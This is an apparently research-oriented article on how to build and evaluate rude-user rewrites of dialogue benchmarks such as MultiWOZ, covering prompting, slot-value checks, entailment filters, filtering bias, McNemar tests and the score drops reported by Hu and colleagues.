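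Reading a few rewrites will not reveal this repetition. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had six models reply to political posts on X in place of 1,186 real users. Over a small number of posts, the models' vocabulary was more varied than the users', but it became more repetitive as more posts were counted.

Nudo and colleagues also found that models can be more toxic than the users they imitate. Models given only a user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies. When they were given the user's biography and 30 of the user's posts, toxicity increased, and Google's models exceeded the human rate of about 5%. Nearly all the models tended to write replies more toxic than the typical post they had been shown, and Google's models often wrote replies at least as toxic as the most toxic of the 30.

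Examples therefore influence the model more than a description does, but the model may copy the most extreme one. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, also found examples more useful when they tried to make a model's social media replies sound human. Examples of a user's writing helped modestly, while descriptions of the user did not help or made the text easier to recognise as a model's. They also generated 20 candidates for each reply and chose the most human-sounding one, which made it less similar in meaning to the real reply. Someone who generates several harsh rewrites and keeps the most convincing one may lose content in the same way.

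Subtle hostility seems to be harder for models than open anger. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play 800 fictional characters and used other models to deduct points for out-of-character behaviour. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. In one scene, two scheming villains were supposed to test each other with charm and deception, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and physical threats.

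Some of Yi and colleagues' results are encouraging for harsh rewrites, however, which call for angry customers rather than scheming villains. The villains who lost the fewest points included Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, whose listed traits include "impulsive" and "irritable", and a minor character from *Les Misérables* listed as arrogant and sarcastic. The pattern is tentative because it rests on individual characters, but it fits the idea that models can write a customer who loses their temper, though they may turn a coldly sarcastic one into someone who just shouts.

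These studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse or exaggerate to a different degree. A researcher can check this by generating about a hundred rewrites of each kind with the chosen model and counting refusals, mild turns and repeated phrases.

Language models also make neutral rewrites easy to produce, so there is little reason to leave out that control. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of models playing social deduction games, gives a detailed prompt for one. The model must reword every clause while keeping the number of sentences, vocabulary difficulty, politeness and directness about the same. Under the prompt, changing one or two words does not count as a paraphrase. If the same model writes the harsh and neutral versions, many of its habits of phrasing will appear in both and largely cancel out in the comparison.

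### Showing the model the conversation

A single turn often doesn't contain enough information for a good rewrite. If the user says "Yes, that one", a model given only those words has no context for what the user might be impatient about, so it may produce a generic insult or invent a request.

In *Conversation Style Transfer using Few-Shot Learning*, Roy, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested how context affects rewrites of customer service dialogues, though they rewrote the agents' turns and not the customers'. In their example, a newly married customer wants to add a spouse to an insurance policy, and the chatbot replies, "What is your ID?" A model that sees only this question may make it friendlier by adding "I am sorry to hear that," while a model that sees the conversation can write "I can help with that." Human judges found the style strongest when the model rewrote turns in isolation,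 but they found the rewrites more appropriate and more faithful in meaning when it also saw the preceding turns.

Roy and colleagues also worked around the shortage of pairs. Their language model first reduces a conversation to a style-free version, then rewrites that version in the target style. People only have to write style-free versions of a few example conversations, which is easier than imitating someone's style. To produce harsh rewrites, a researcher could take real angry messages, write a calm version of each, and use the pairs as examples of calm-to-angry rewriting.

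Hu and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and BART on single turns, although the human writers had seen the whole conversation. In one human rewrite, the customer complains that the clerk has again forgotten to give the contact number and type of car. That makes sense after the earlier turns, but a model given only the polite turn can't infer what the clerk forgot. Training on many such pairs could lead it to add complaints at random, including accusations about things that never happened.

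If the model sees the earlier conversation, it may repeat a destination or a day from it, and the harsh turn then gives the system more help than the original did. The prompt should therefore forbid details that the original turn lacks. It should also leave out later turns, because otherwise the customer may complain about a mistake the clerk hasn't made yet.

### Keeping names and times intact

Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Lose the Message While Paraphrasing*, studied how to change a sentence's formality without losing its important details. A rewritten pizza order, for example, must keep the type of pizza, the address and the delivery time. The researchers built a collection of task dialogues in matching formal and informal versions, marked these details, and compared how well different methods kept them. A modified version of LEWIS, a method that edits parts of a sentence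 and does not need paired examples, did better than every other method they tested.

Because MultiWOZ's annotations already list the slots and values, software can easily protect the values during rewriting. It can replace values such as "Clare College" and "18:00" with placeholders, have the model rewrite the rest, and put the values back afterwards. If a placeholder is missing from the rewrite, the software runs the model again.

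Keeping names and numbers in their original form does not protect the rest of the request. The model can still drop "Pick me up", turn a question about a booking into an order to make one, or lose the "not" in "not the expensive one". Keeping the original form also leaves "18:00" where an impatient person might write "6", so the harsh versions are a little tidier than they should be, which may make them easier for the system.

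### Adding a rude prefix

The safest way to keep a request intact is to have a program put "Listen, you idiot." in front of every user turn and leave the rest unchanged. This costs nothing and never alters a time or an address. It is especially useful for exam questions, where changing one word can change the right answer. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), for example, compares how GPT, Gemini and Llama models answer questions asked in very polite, neutral and very rude tones, and the comparison is valid only if the three versions of each question differ in nothing but tone.

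A prefix also makes it easy to build a control. "It's cloudy today." is about as long as "Listen, you idiot." and equally irrelevant to the task, so the difference in performance between the two shows how much of the effect comes from the insult. Researchers should use several rude prefixes, because a test with only one measures just the effect of that sentence.

However, the method covers a narrow range of rudeness. It can add an insult, a threat or a demand to hurry, but it cannot remove courtesy or make the request itself sarcastic. "Listen, you idiot. Could you please find me a train to Cambridge?" is an odd thing for an angry person to write. It is also fairly easy for a system to handle, because the second sentence is the kind of polite request developers trained it on.

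## Checking that the request survived the rewrite

Adding a rude prefix leaves the original request unchanged, but every other way of making a user turn harsher can damage the request. If a system fails on a damaged request, the failure isn't evidence of how it handles rudeness.

The invented request "I need a train from Norwich to Cambridge on Tuesday that arrives by 10:15" fills four slots: departure, destination, day and arrival time. Here are three harsh rewrites of it.

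| Harsh rewrite | Change to the request | Sensible reply | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Norwich to Cambridge, Tuesday, there by 10:15. Don't make me ask twice." | None | Offer a train that arrives by 10:15 | Success, as it should be |
| "Norwich to Cambridge on Tuesday morning, and if I'm late, that's on you." | "By 10:15" has become "morning" | Offer any morning train, or ask for a time | Failure if the train arrives at 11:15, because the user goal still says 10:15 |
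| "Norwich to Cambridge, Tuesday, there by 10:15. First class, I'm not sitting with the peasants." | A new demand | Explain whether first class is available | A system that ignores the demand scores at least as well as one that deals with it |

A few damaged rewrites can lower scores enough to look like an effect of tone. Suppose a system completes 90% of intact requests, polite or rude, and one rewrite in ten lacks a value the system needs. It will score 81% on the rewrites, a relative drop of 10% that tone did not cause. Hu and colleagues found drops of 7.5% to 15.8% in the Combined score. Their writers' average rating of 4.68 out of 5 for content preservation is reassuring but doesn't rule out this problem, since the average would be the same if 92% of turns scored 5 and 8% scored 1.

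Researchers can look for damaged rewrites by matching slot values, by asking a model, by asking people to rate the rewrites, or by having people carry out the task. (When a simulated user writes its turns during the conversation, the corresponding check is goal alignment, meaning whether that user has conveyed everything the system needs.)

### Matching slot values

The easiest check is a program that searches the rewrite for each value annotated for the original turn. It has to allow for different ways of writing the same value. In *Don’t Lose the Message While Paraphrasing*, Babakov and colleagues first convert both texts to a standard form, so that "fourteen" matches "14" and "nine in the morning" matches "9am".

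This finds lost values but not added ones. *CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) needed to find both, because it used a model to write new user turns for MultiWOZ from lists of slots and values. Some turns left out a value, such as the number of people for a restaurant booking, and others added one, such as a booking time of 18:00. A matching program removed the turns with missing values. To remove those with added values, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the slots in a turn, and they discarded any turn in which it found a slot that wasn't on the list. About 92% of the slots it detected were actually in the turn, and it detected about 94% of the slots that were present. It could not have caught the demand for first class, because MultiWOZ has no slot for that.

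Li and colleagues required a rewrite to contain a value only if the user had to supply it. If the clerk has just offered the 10:15 train and the user answers "Fine, book it", a faithful rewrite doesn't need to include "10:15".

The annotations are also imperfect. Three people judged 100 of the original turns and found that only 85% expressed exactly what the annotations listed. A program that relies on the annotations alone will therefore reject some faithful rewrites of mislabelled turns. It is safer to require an annotated value in the rewrite only if it appears in the original turn.

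As with placeholders, keeping every value does not protect the rest of the request. "Cambridge to Norwich, Tuesday, there by 10:15" contains all four values but reverses the journey. A question such as "Can you give me the postcode?" has no value to match, so the program can't detect if the rewrite leaves it out. Models often change the meaning when they alter style strongly. Babakov and colleagues started with 1,100 task-dialogue sentences that a model had made clearly more informal, and 369 of them no longer meant the same as the original.

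### Asking a model whether the request still follows

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "There by 10:15" entails "there by noon", but not the other way round. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) uses a model to check entailment in both directions between a set of facts and a text written from them. The text has omitted something if it doesn't entail the facts, and has added something if the facts don't entail it.

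This check catches both faults in the train example. The "Tuesday morning" rewrite doesn't entail an arrival by 10:15, and the original doesn't entail first class. But the original doesn't entail "Don't make me ask twice" either, so a strict two-way check would also reject the good rewrite. The model has to compare only what the user wants done and ignore the abuse.

A check built for ordinary paraphrases can fail in the same way. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined two-way entailment with a second model that judged whether two questions had the same meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with this procedure 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. However, the judging model's instructions also forbid any change of sentiment. That rule makes sense for neutral rewrites, but it would reject most rewrites that contain insults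 or threats.

Models are much better at judging whether a rewrite preserved the content when they know which style change to disregard. *Mind the Style Gap* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) built 500 examples that included strong style changes and deliberate content errors. In one, the president of China has lunch with Brazil's first lady instead of its president. When Llama 3 70B was told the intended style and asked to rate content preservation, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.82. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how close two sentences are in meaning, correlated at 0.01. On existing collections of rewrites without planted errors, similarity measures had looked about as good as the prompted model. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* also finds that GPT-4 agrees with people better than traditional measures do, though a Llama model did worse, so the chosen model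 should first be tested on some deliberately damaged rewrites.

For benchmarks with a fixed answer, a simpler check is to show a model the rewrite, the question and the correct answer, and ask whether the answer still follows. This catches a missing detail if the answer depends on it. It won't catch a demand the rewrite added, because the correct answer still follows from a rewrite that also asks for something else.

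Sarcasm is difficult for all of these checks. Suppose "Please book the 05:15 train" is rewritten as "Oh yes, do book the 05:15, because nothing thrills me like getting up at four." The rewrite keeps the value and the verb, but most people would conclude that the customer wants a later train. *Sarc7* (2025) warns that an AI system might carry out a sarcastic command. A system that asked about later trains would interpret this request better than one that made the booking, but it would score lower.

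Models can also wrongly reject a sound sarcastic rewrite. In *Understand the Implication* (2025), a model labelled a plain and a sarcastic account of missing dinner because of work as contradictory. *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) found that the model RoBERTa handled irony well when the intended meaning replaced a word with its opposite ("flattering" with "disgusting"), but regularly failed when the irony was a rhetorical question, like the hotel guest's "Where else?" Current models are much stronger, but these cases are still a reason to have people check the sarcastic rewrites, even if a model checks the rest.

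### Asking people to rate the rewrite or do the task

People can judge whether a rewrite has the same content, and they agree fairly well when the errors are clear. In Pauli and colleagues' examples, three raters per item reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. Agreement was lowest, at 0.65, for rewrites that changed the politeness of emails, the change most like making a user's style harsher.

Raters who see the original request may not notice when the rewrite leaves out necessary information. Someone who has just read "Pick me up from the hotel" knows what "From the hotel. Where else?" refers to and may give it full marks. The system under test does not receive the original, so it may have too little information to interpret the rewrite.

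To check that the request survived, testers can give people the same input as the system, the conversation so far and the harsh turn, and ask them to do the same task. For MultiWOZ, they could fill in the same kind of form that the original clerks used. If their entries match those that other people make from the original turn, the rewrite preserved the request. The comparison is necessary because people also make mistakes on unaltered text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), participants who classified reviews as positive or negative were right about 88.8% of the originals but only 71.9% of versions that programs had altered to mislead a model.

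This is the most convincing check, because it would be unreasonable to expect a system to extract a detail that attentive people can't find. The check still misses demands that the form has no field for, so participants need a box for "anything else the customer wants". People may also guess a missing value correctly from the context, but this matters less because the system has the same context.

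At half a minute per turn, checking all 10,667 turns in Hu and colleagues' corpus this way would take one person 89 hours. A random sample is often enough to estimate the error rate. If people check 300 sampled turns and find none damaged, the true rate is probably below 1%. But even at 1%, about 7% of dialogues with seven user turns would contain a damaged turn, so sampling can only supplement the automatic checks.

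### What rewriting costs by itself

A rewrite can pass every check and still be harder for a system than the original just because the wording is unfamiliar. Neutral rewrites separate this effect from the effect of harshness. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly treats plain paraphrase and changes of tone as different tests.

How much rewriting lowers performance varies a great deal between tasks. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using plain paraphrases and mild changes of tone, none of them rude. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, mostly downwards, and never by more than 7.3. But for up to 23% of individual questions, a model's most common result across the different wordings differed from its result on the original. A single failed harsh dialogue, such as the taxi booking, is therefore very weak evidence, even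 if its original succeeded.

Rewording reduces performance more on other tasks. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) examines systems that decide when to look up documents, and finds that they are substantially less accurate on questions that people had reworded, in all three runs of the experiment. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), a model reworded financial search queries under instructions to keep all technical terms and add no constraints, but the search results still got worse for 23.6% of the queries. When the model was free to expand and clarify, results got worse for 42.4%.

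The closest evidence for MultiWOZ is more encouraging. Li and colleagues translated user turns into German and back, and the accuracy of three programs that track the dialogue state fell by at most 2%. This probably understates the effect of rewording, because they kept the original turn whenever no paraphrase passed their filter. Their measure also differs from the Combined score, so their 2% isn't directly comparable to the drops that Hu and colleagues found. If rewording alone also lowered Hu and colleagues' scores by about 2%, harshness or lost content would have to explain most of the drop. If it lowered them by closer to 7%, it could account for nearly all of the smallest drop.

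### Truong and colleagues' three-way comparison

In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) combined rewriting, filtering and a neutral control in one large experiment. They studied writing style in general, and none of their personas was a rude customer. But their procedure would also work for harsh rewrites, and it shows how hard it is to rule out lost content.

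They began with 100 short descriptions of people, such as a strict library volunteer and a competitive badminton coach. To each they added one of 12 attributes, such as "elderly", "less than high school-educated" or a native language, which produced 1,200 personas. A language model played each persona and rewrote the texts of three benchmarks:

- CoQA, which has 500 passages with 10 to 25 short-answer questions each
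- CosmosQA, which has 5,675 texts with multiple-choice questions about common sense
- DS-1000, which has 1,000 programming tasks in data science

Truong and colleagues instructed the model to keep the key information, add nothing and refuse if it could not rephrase a text. As a neutral control, the model also rewrote the texts in Standard American English. Two models, Gemma-3-27b and Qwen-3-32b, then judged whether the correct answers still followed from each rewrite. They agreed in about 85% of cases. Truong's team based their main results on Gemma's judgements and used the disputed cases to estimate the uncertainty. They then ran ten models from four families, with 1 billion to 109 billion parameters, on the original, neutral and persona versions.

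Nearly every model scored lower on average across personas than on the neutral rewrites. Truong and colleagues also compared the highest-scoring quarter of personas with the lowest-scoring quarter. They report average gaps of 20 percentage points on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000, but the chart behind these figures plots relative changes, so the absolute differences are much smaller. Their example is Qwen-3-32b, which fell from 0.14 to 0.12 on CoQA's similarity score, from 78% to 73% accuracy on CosmosQA, and from 18% to 12% on DS-1000, a relative loss of a third but an absolute loss of six percentage points.

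Sorting personas by score and then comparing the extremes would produce some gap even if style made no difference. One check is whether different models had trouble with the same personas. They did on CoQA, where the average correlation between models was 0.84, and to some extent on DS-1000, where it was 0.44. On CosmosQA the correlation was only 0.07, so the gap there may reflect chance or the quirks of individual models more than any style that is hard for all of them.

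But the models may agree on CoQA either because a style that is hard for one is hard for the others, or because the persona's rewrites lost information that every model needs. Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models. Nine of these were "less than high school-educated", and a model imitating such a writer may well use vaguer words.

Truong and colleagues print a rewrite that shows this happening. In the original story, an elderly Chinese neighbour brings the narrator soup. The neighbour's daughter, Nicole, bought the house next door "last October" and is now in Shanghai. In the rewrite, the daughter has no name, bought the house "a while back" and is in China. The paper highlights a question that the tested model got wrong, about the first phrase the narrator learns. The rewrite keeps the answer to that question ("thank you")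 but lacks the details needed to answer one about the daughter's name or the month of the purchase.

The filter did not remove every such rewrite. Truong and colleagues kept a rewritten text if the answers to at least 75% of its questions still followed, so a passage with 20 questions could stay in with five that had become unanswerable. Keeping only the questions that passed made no meaningful difference, which removes much of this worry, but that test still relied on the filter's judgments, which could be wrong. In a trial with 77 deliberately falsified answers, Gemma accepted 13% and Qwen none. Truong and colleagues still preferred Gemma because it approved fewer of the actual rewrites.

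They argue that their strict filtering makes the measured effect of style a lower bound, partly because scores fell in about 88% of cases when they added disputed rewrites back in. But we would also expect scores to fall if the disputed rewrites were missing more information. To tell the two explanations apart, people could try to answer the questions from a sample of the disputed texts.

The neutral control, written in Standard American English, also had a higher reading level than the original CoQA passages, at about grade 12 in American schools compared with about grade 9. The lowest-scoring personas wrote at about grade 8, closer to the originals than the control was. Comparing these personas with the control therefore mixes the effects of their peculiarities with the effect of plainer writing. A neutral rewrite for a harsh-user test should match the original's reading level and length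 as well as its politeness.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a language model simplifies the way people write, and that their personas don't show how any real group writes. They recommend human-written data where it is available, and see their method as groundwork for studies with real participants.

### How filtering can bias the result

Removing damaged rewrites is necessary, but it changes which requests are in the test. Long requests with many details are more likely to lose a detail in the rewrite, so the filter removes more of them, and they tend to be the hardest for the system.

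Suppose a system completes 95% of a benchmark's 100 short requests and 60% of its 100 long ones, for an overall score of 77.5%. The filter removes the harsh rewrites of 10 short requests and 50 long ones. If harshness has no effect, the system will score 82.5% on the remaining rewrites, and harshness will seem to help. If harshness lowers the completion rate by five percentage points on both kinds of request, the system will score 77.5%, the same as on the originals, and harshness will seem to have no effect.

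The simplest fix is to remove the original and neutral versions of a request whenever its harsh rewrite fails the check. All three scores then cover the same requests, and the five-point drop reappears. But the result applies to a benchmark with fewer hard requests than the published one.

Truong and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting. They sorted the original texts into ten groups by difficulty, using the average score of all ten models. They then calculated the score on the surviving rewrites separately for each group and gave the group the weight it had in the full benchmark:

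corrected score = sum over groups of (group's share of the originals × score on its surviving rewrites)

In the invented example where the harsher style really lowers the score by five points, the system scores 90% on short rewritten requests and 55% on long ones. Half of the originals were short, so the corrected score is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 55 = 72.5%, five points below the score on the originals.

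Weighting by difficulty works only if, among equally difficult requests, the rewrites that survive the filter resemble those it removed. A filter that misreads sarcasm will remove sarcastic rewrites and keep curt ones, and weighting by difficulty can't correct for that. Refusals have a similar effect. Gemma refused to rephrase 21% of the CosmosQA texts and 10% of the programming tasks, but none of the CoQA texts. Truong and colleagues also weighted each persona by its number of surviving rewrites when they averaged across personas. In a harsh-user test, the same rule would give the least weight to the kinds of rudeness that are hardest to generate or check.

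If the filter model is also one of the systems under test, it may approve the rewrites it understands and then do well on them. Gemma and Qwen had both roles in Truong and colleagues' experiment. Gemma still scored poorly with 12 of the 14 weakest personas, so any advantage was limited, but using a separate model as the filter avoids this risk.

A stricter filter is not necessarily fairer, and an effect of one or two points may depend on which filter is used. When Faghih and colleagues required a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to approve each paraphrase of their maths problems, the average number of paraphrases per problem fell from 8.4 to 4.4. Their main finding held, but some small differences changed direction. For example, Llama-3 8B's score based on the most common result across all wordings went from 1.6 points below its score on the originals to 0.9 points above it.

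For a harsh-user test, researchers should report how many rewrites the filter removed for each kind of harshness, and have people attempt the task on a sample of the rejected rewrites. If people complete the task correctly for most of them, the filter is discarding valid requests, and the test is probably milder than intended.

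## Measuring the drop on rewritten dialogues

Hu and colleagues ran six task-oriented dialogue systems on the 1,573 dialogues in their corpus, once with the original user turns and once with the harsh rewrites. They used the developers' published trained versions of AuGPT and PPTOD, and trained the other four systems on MultiWOZ using the developers' code. The table gives each score on the originals, followed by the score on the harsh rewrites.

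| System | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined | Change in Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 78.2 → 72.8 | 57.6 → 52.5 | 17.9 → 16.0 | 85.8 → 78.7 | −8.3% |
| LABES | 75.4 → 70.1 | 59.1 → 53.0 | 18.1 → 16.8 | 85.4 → 78.4 | −8.2% |
| MinTL | 75.9 → 70.5 | 62.2 → 54.9 | 20.1 → 17.4 | 89.2 → 80.1 | −10.2% |
| UBAR | 85.5 → 81.1 | 68.3 → 61.7 | 15.1 → 12.4 | 92.0 → 83.7 | −9.0% |
| AuGPT | 75.6 → 72.2 | 56.6 → 51.3 | 17.9 → 15.9 | 84.0 → 77.7 | −7.5% |
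| PPTOD | 82.3 → 71.1 | 66.1 → 52.3 | 18.9 → 16.7 | 93.1 → 78.4 | −15.8% |

Every system did worse on the harsh rewrites by every measure. PPTOD had the highest Combined score on the original dialogues, but it dropped the most and tied for fourth on the rewrites.

BLEU is hard to interpret for harsh rewrites, and it accounts for 15% (PPTOD) to 33% (UBAR) of the lost points. Leaving BLEU out changes little, since the average of Inform and Success still fell by 6.6% to 16.8%.

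PPTOD lost 13.8 points on Success, about nine of them because it more often failed to offer a suitable hotel, restaurant or train. When it did make a suitable offer, it gave every requested detail 74% of the time on the rewrites, compared with 80% on the originals.

Hu and colleagues published a journal version of the study in 2025, but the scores date from 2022. All six systems predate current language models, so their scores are not evidence of how current models handle rude users.

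### What human judges found

Hu and colleagues also had people judge UBAR and PPTOD, the two systems with the best automatic scores. Four judges assessed a random sample of 50 original dialogues and the 50 matching rewrites, with at least two judges for each dialogue. They decided whether the system had met the user's goal (Success). They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well it understood the user (comprehension) and how fitting and human-like its replies were (appropriateness).

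| System | Success | Comprehension | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 80% → 70% | 4.68 → 4.47 | 4.43 → 4.38 |
| PPTOD | 78% → 64% | 4.64 → 4.32 | 4.45 → 4.41 |

The judges agreed well on Success, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement). They counted more successes for both systems than the scoring program did, but the losses were similar. PPTOD fell 14 points by the judges' ratings and 13.8 by the program's, while UBAR fell 10 and 6.6.

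The appropriateness of the replies hardly changed. "Have a great day!" can be a natural reply to a customer who has just told the clerk to get lost, even if the customer still needs a train. A company that checks only whether its system's replies sound reasonable could therefore miss most of the drop in performance.

The judges could also see which customers were rude, and this may have influenced them. Some may have sympathised with the system, and others may have noticed a fault only because the customer complained about it. A study could avoid this by showing the judges only the user's goal and the system's replies when they decide on Success.

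### Whether the difference could be chance

With only fifty pairs, some of the difference could be due to chance. McNemar's test is the standard way to check this when each item has two yes-or-no results. It uses only the pairs in which the two results differ.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with two methods and 20 tasks. Both methods succeed on seven tasks and both fail on four, so these 11 drop out. One method succeeds alone on eight of the remaining nine tasks, and the other succeeds alone on one. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine tasks would be like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction:

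p = 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 2⁹ = 0.039

This is below 0.05, the customary threshold for calling a difference statistically significant.

In the human evaluation, UBAR succeeded on 40 of the 50 original dialogues and 35 of the rewrites, a net loss of five. Hu and colleagues don't report how many dialogues changed in each direction. Even if five went from success to failure and none improved, which would be the strongest evidence of a real effect, the exact two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the threshold. PPTOD fell from 39 successes to 32, a net loss of seven, and whether that drop is significant depends on how many dialogues went from failure to success.

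| Dialogues that improved | UBAR: dialogues that got worse | UBAR: exact p (mid-p) | PPTOD: dialogues that got worse | PPTOD: exact p (mid-p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.063 (0.031) | 7 | 0.016 (0.008) |
| 1 | 6 | 0.125 (0.070) | 8 | 0.039 (0.021) |
| 2 | 7 | 0.180 (0.109) | 9 | 0.065 (0.039) |
| 3 | 8 | 0.227 (0.146) | 10 | 0.092 (0.057) |

PPTOD's loss is significant by the exact test if at most one dialogue improved. A few improvements would not be surprising, because rewording a request sometimes helps by chance.

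The exact test is a common choice for small samples. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses it when fewer than 25 pairs differ. But *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found it too cautious and favoured the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Under mid-p, UBAR's loss would be significant if no dialogue improved, and PPTOD's would be significant if at most two did. Researchers should therefore choose the version before they see the results.

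These calculations assume one verdict per dialogue, although at least two judges assessed each one. The percentages fit this assumption because all the Success figures from the human evaluation are even numbers. Fifty verdicts can give only even percentages, whereas 100 separate ratings could also have given odd ones.

A larger human evaluation would have been more informative. Suppose a harsh style turns 14% of dialogues from success to failure and 4% from failure to success. A study would need about 140 pairs of original and rewritten dialogues to have an 80% chance of detecting the net drop at the 0.05 level.

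The automatic scores are much less affected by chance because they cover 1,573 pairs. DAMD had the smallest loss on Success, at 5.1 points, or about 80 dialogues net. In the least favourable case, DAMD succeeded on the rewrite of every dialogue where it had failed on the original. Even with the resulting 667 improvements and 747 losses, the p-value would be below 0.04. The other five systems' losses on Success are also significant in their least favourable cases.

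So the rewrites really were harder for these systems. But the test treats the dialogues as independent, and only eight people wrote the harsh versions. A low p-value suggests that the drop would recur with more dialogues by the same writers, and is weaker evidence that it would recur with other writers.

### Length, similarity and rudeness

To find out what made the rewrites difficult, Hu and colleagues ranked them by average turn length, politeness rating and similarity to the original. For each ranking, they divided the dialogues into five equal groups of about 315 and compared PPTOD's drop across the groups. The other systems showed similar trends.

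PPTOD's Inform, Success and Combined scores fell further as the rewrites got longer. Its performance also dropped sharply in the fifth of dialogues least similar to their originals. Combined fell most in the second-rudest fifth, not the rudest, which suggests that rudeness itself was not the main problem.

That peak may be partly chance. If a quarter of the dialogues in each group went from success to failure and a tenth went the other way, the difference between two groups' drops on Success would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. A gap of up to nine points could then easily be chance. Each dialogue's politeness score is also an average of subjective ratings, so many dialogues near the boundary could have been placed in either group.

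If the peak is real, the kind of harshness may matter more than the amount. Hu and colleagues suggest that sharp but less abusive turns are more complex and so confuse the system more. In their example from the second-rudest fifth, the tired customer orders a taxi to arrive by 18:00. PPTOD books it and gives the type of car but not the phone number. When the customer complains about the missing details and asks, "How do you expect me to contact the driver?", PPTOD replies that it was unable to make the booking.

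The customer needs a phone number but expresses this as a reproach. A system that ignores the reproach misses the request, whereas it could ignore "you useless CSA" and still find a train. The difficulty may come from indirectness, and polite users can be indirect too. Running the same dialogue with "I still have no way of contacting the driver" would help separate the effect of indirectness from that of rudeness.

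In their example from the rudest fifth, the customer gives two different destinations. The customer first asks for a train to Cambridge, but when PPTOD asks where the journey starts, the customer answers, "I am going to Peterborough". PPTOD then finds no suitable train. Hu and colleagues do not print the original turns, so it is unclear whether the contradiction was already in MultiWOZ or whether the writer introduced it by turning a departure into a destination. A polite customer who gave the same answer could have caused the same failure.

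Length, heavy paraphrase and lost content are therefore all possible causes of the drop, and the three rankings can't separate them. Hu and colleagues ranked dialogues by the average length of the rewritten turns, not by how many words the writer had added. A long rewrite may come from a long original, which has more details to lose.

Low similarity is just as ambiguous. A rewrite can differ from its original because the writer added three insults, changed the wording, or left out the arrival time. Hu and colleagues used cosine similarity, which had almost no correlation with human ratings of content preservation in Pauli and colleagues' test. Neutral rewrites of the same length would help separate these causes.

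### What rewording costs without rudeness

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, measured how much a plain paraphrase affects performance on MultiWOZ. They gave a language model the meaning of a user turn in coded form, such as a train to Cambridge arriving by 20:45, and had it write a new sentence. One result was "Yes, to Cambridge, and I would like to arrive by 20:45." They restored any values the model had changed and discarded paraphrases with missing or extra information. The paraphrases changed 74% of the words on average.

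Five models then had to recover the coded meaning from each turn. The score was F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Model | F1 on originals | F1 on paraphrases | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 91.33 | 87.20 | 4.13 |
| BERT | 93.40 | 88.51 | 4.89 |
| ToD-BERT | 93.28 | 88.95 | 4.33 |
| CopyNet | 90.97 | 87.40 | 3.57 |
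| GPT-2 | 91.53 | 88.23 | 3.30 |

Damaged paraphrases may have caused some of this loss. When people checked 1,000 of them, they found the coded meaning correct in 97.7%.

A loss of three to five points in F1 can't be compared directly with a 7.5% to 15.8% drop in Combined, because F1 measures errors in understanding individual turns, whereas a single error can make a whole dialogue fail on Inform or Success. If a paraphrase causes four extra errors per hundred turns and one of the four is serious enough to make the dialogue fail, about 7% of dialogues with seven user turns would fail for this reason (1 − 0.99⁷). For comparison, five of the six systems in the 2022 study lost between 5.1 and 7.3 points on Success.

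This rough calculation shows that ordinary rewording could produce a drop of the size that Hu and colleagues found in most of their systems, though PPTOD's loss of 13.8 points is harder to explain this way. The calculation doesn't prove that rewording caused the drop, and it depends heavily on how many errors are serious. Li and colleagues found much smaller losses when they reworded MultiWOZ turns by translating them into German and back.

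AuGPT's result also fits the paraphrase explanation. Its developers had varied the wording of its training data by adding text translated into another language and back, and it had the smallest drop of the six systems. This is weak evidence, because AuGPT differs from the other systems in many ways and the drops for LABES and DAMD were almost as small.

Liu and colleagues also added the hesitations and corrections of ordinary speech to MultiWOZ turns and calculated how much each type contributed to the errors of MILU and BERT. Repeated words and false starts ("I just I want to go to Cambridge") made almost no difference. Adding "um" and "uh" lowered performance by about two points, and corrections such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge" lowered it by more than five.

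Extra words therefore seem to do the most harm when they include another value that could fill a slot. If the same is true of harsh turns, "you idiot" should do little damage, while "I've been standing here since 15:00" could lead the system to record 15:00 as the departure time. This might explain why the rudest dialogues weren't the hardest, though nobody has tested it on the harsh rewrites.

The effect of wording also depends on what a system has learned. In *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) asked trained staff to reword requests from two benchmarks, ATIS (questions about air travel) and Snips (commands to a voice assistant). The staff changed only the words around the slot values, leaving every name and date intact. The researchers then tested a BERT-based model.

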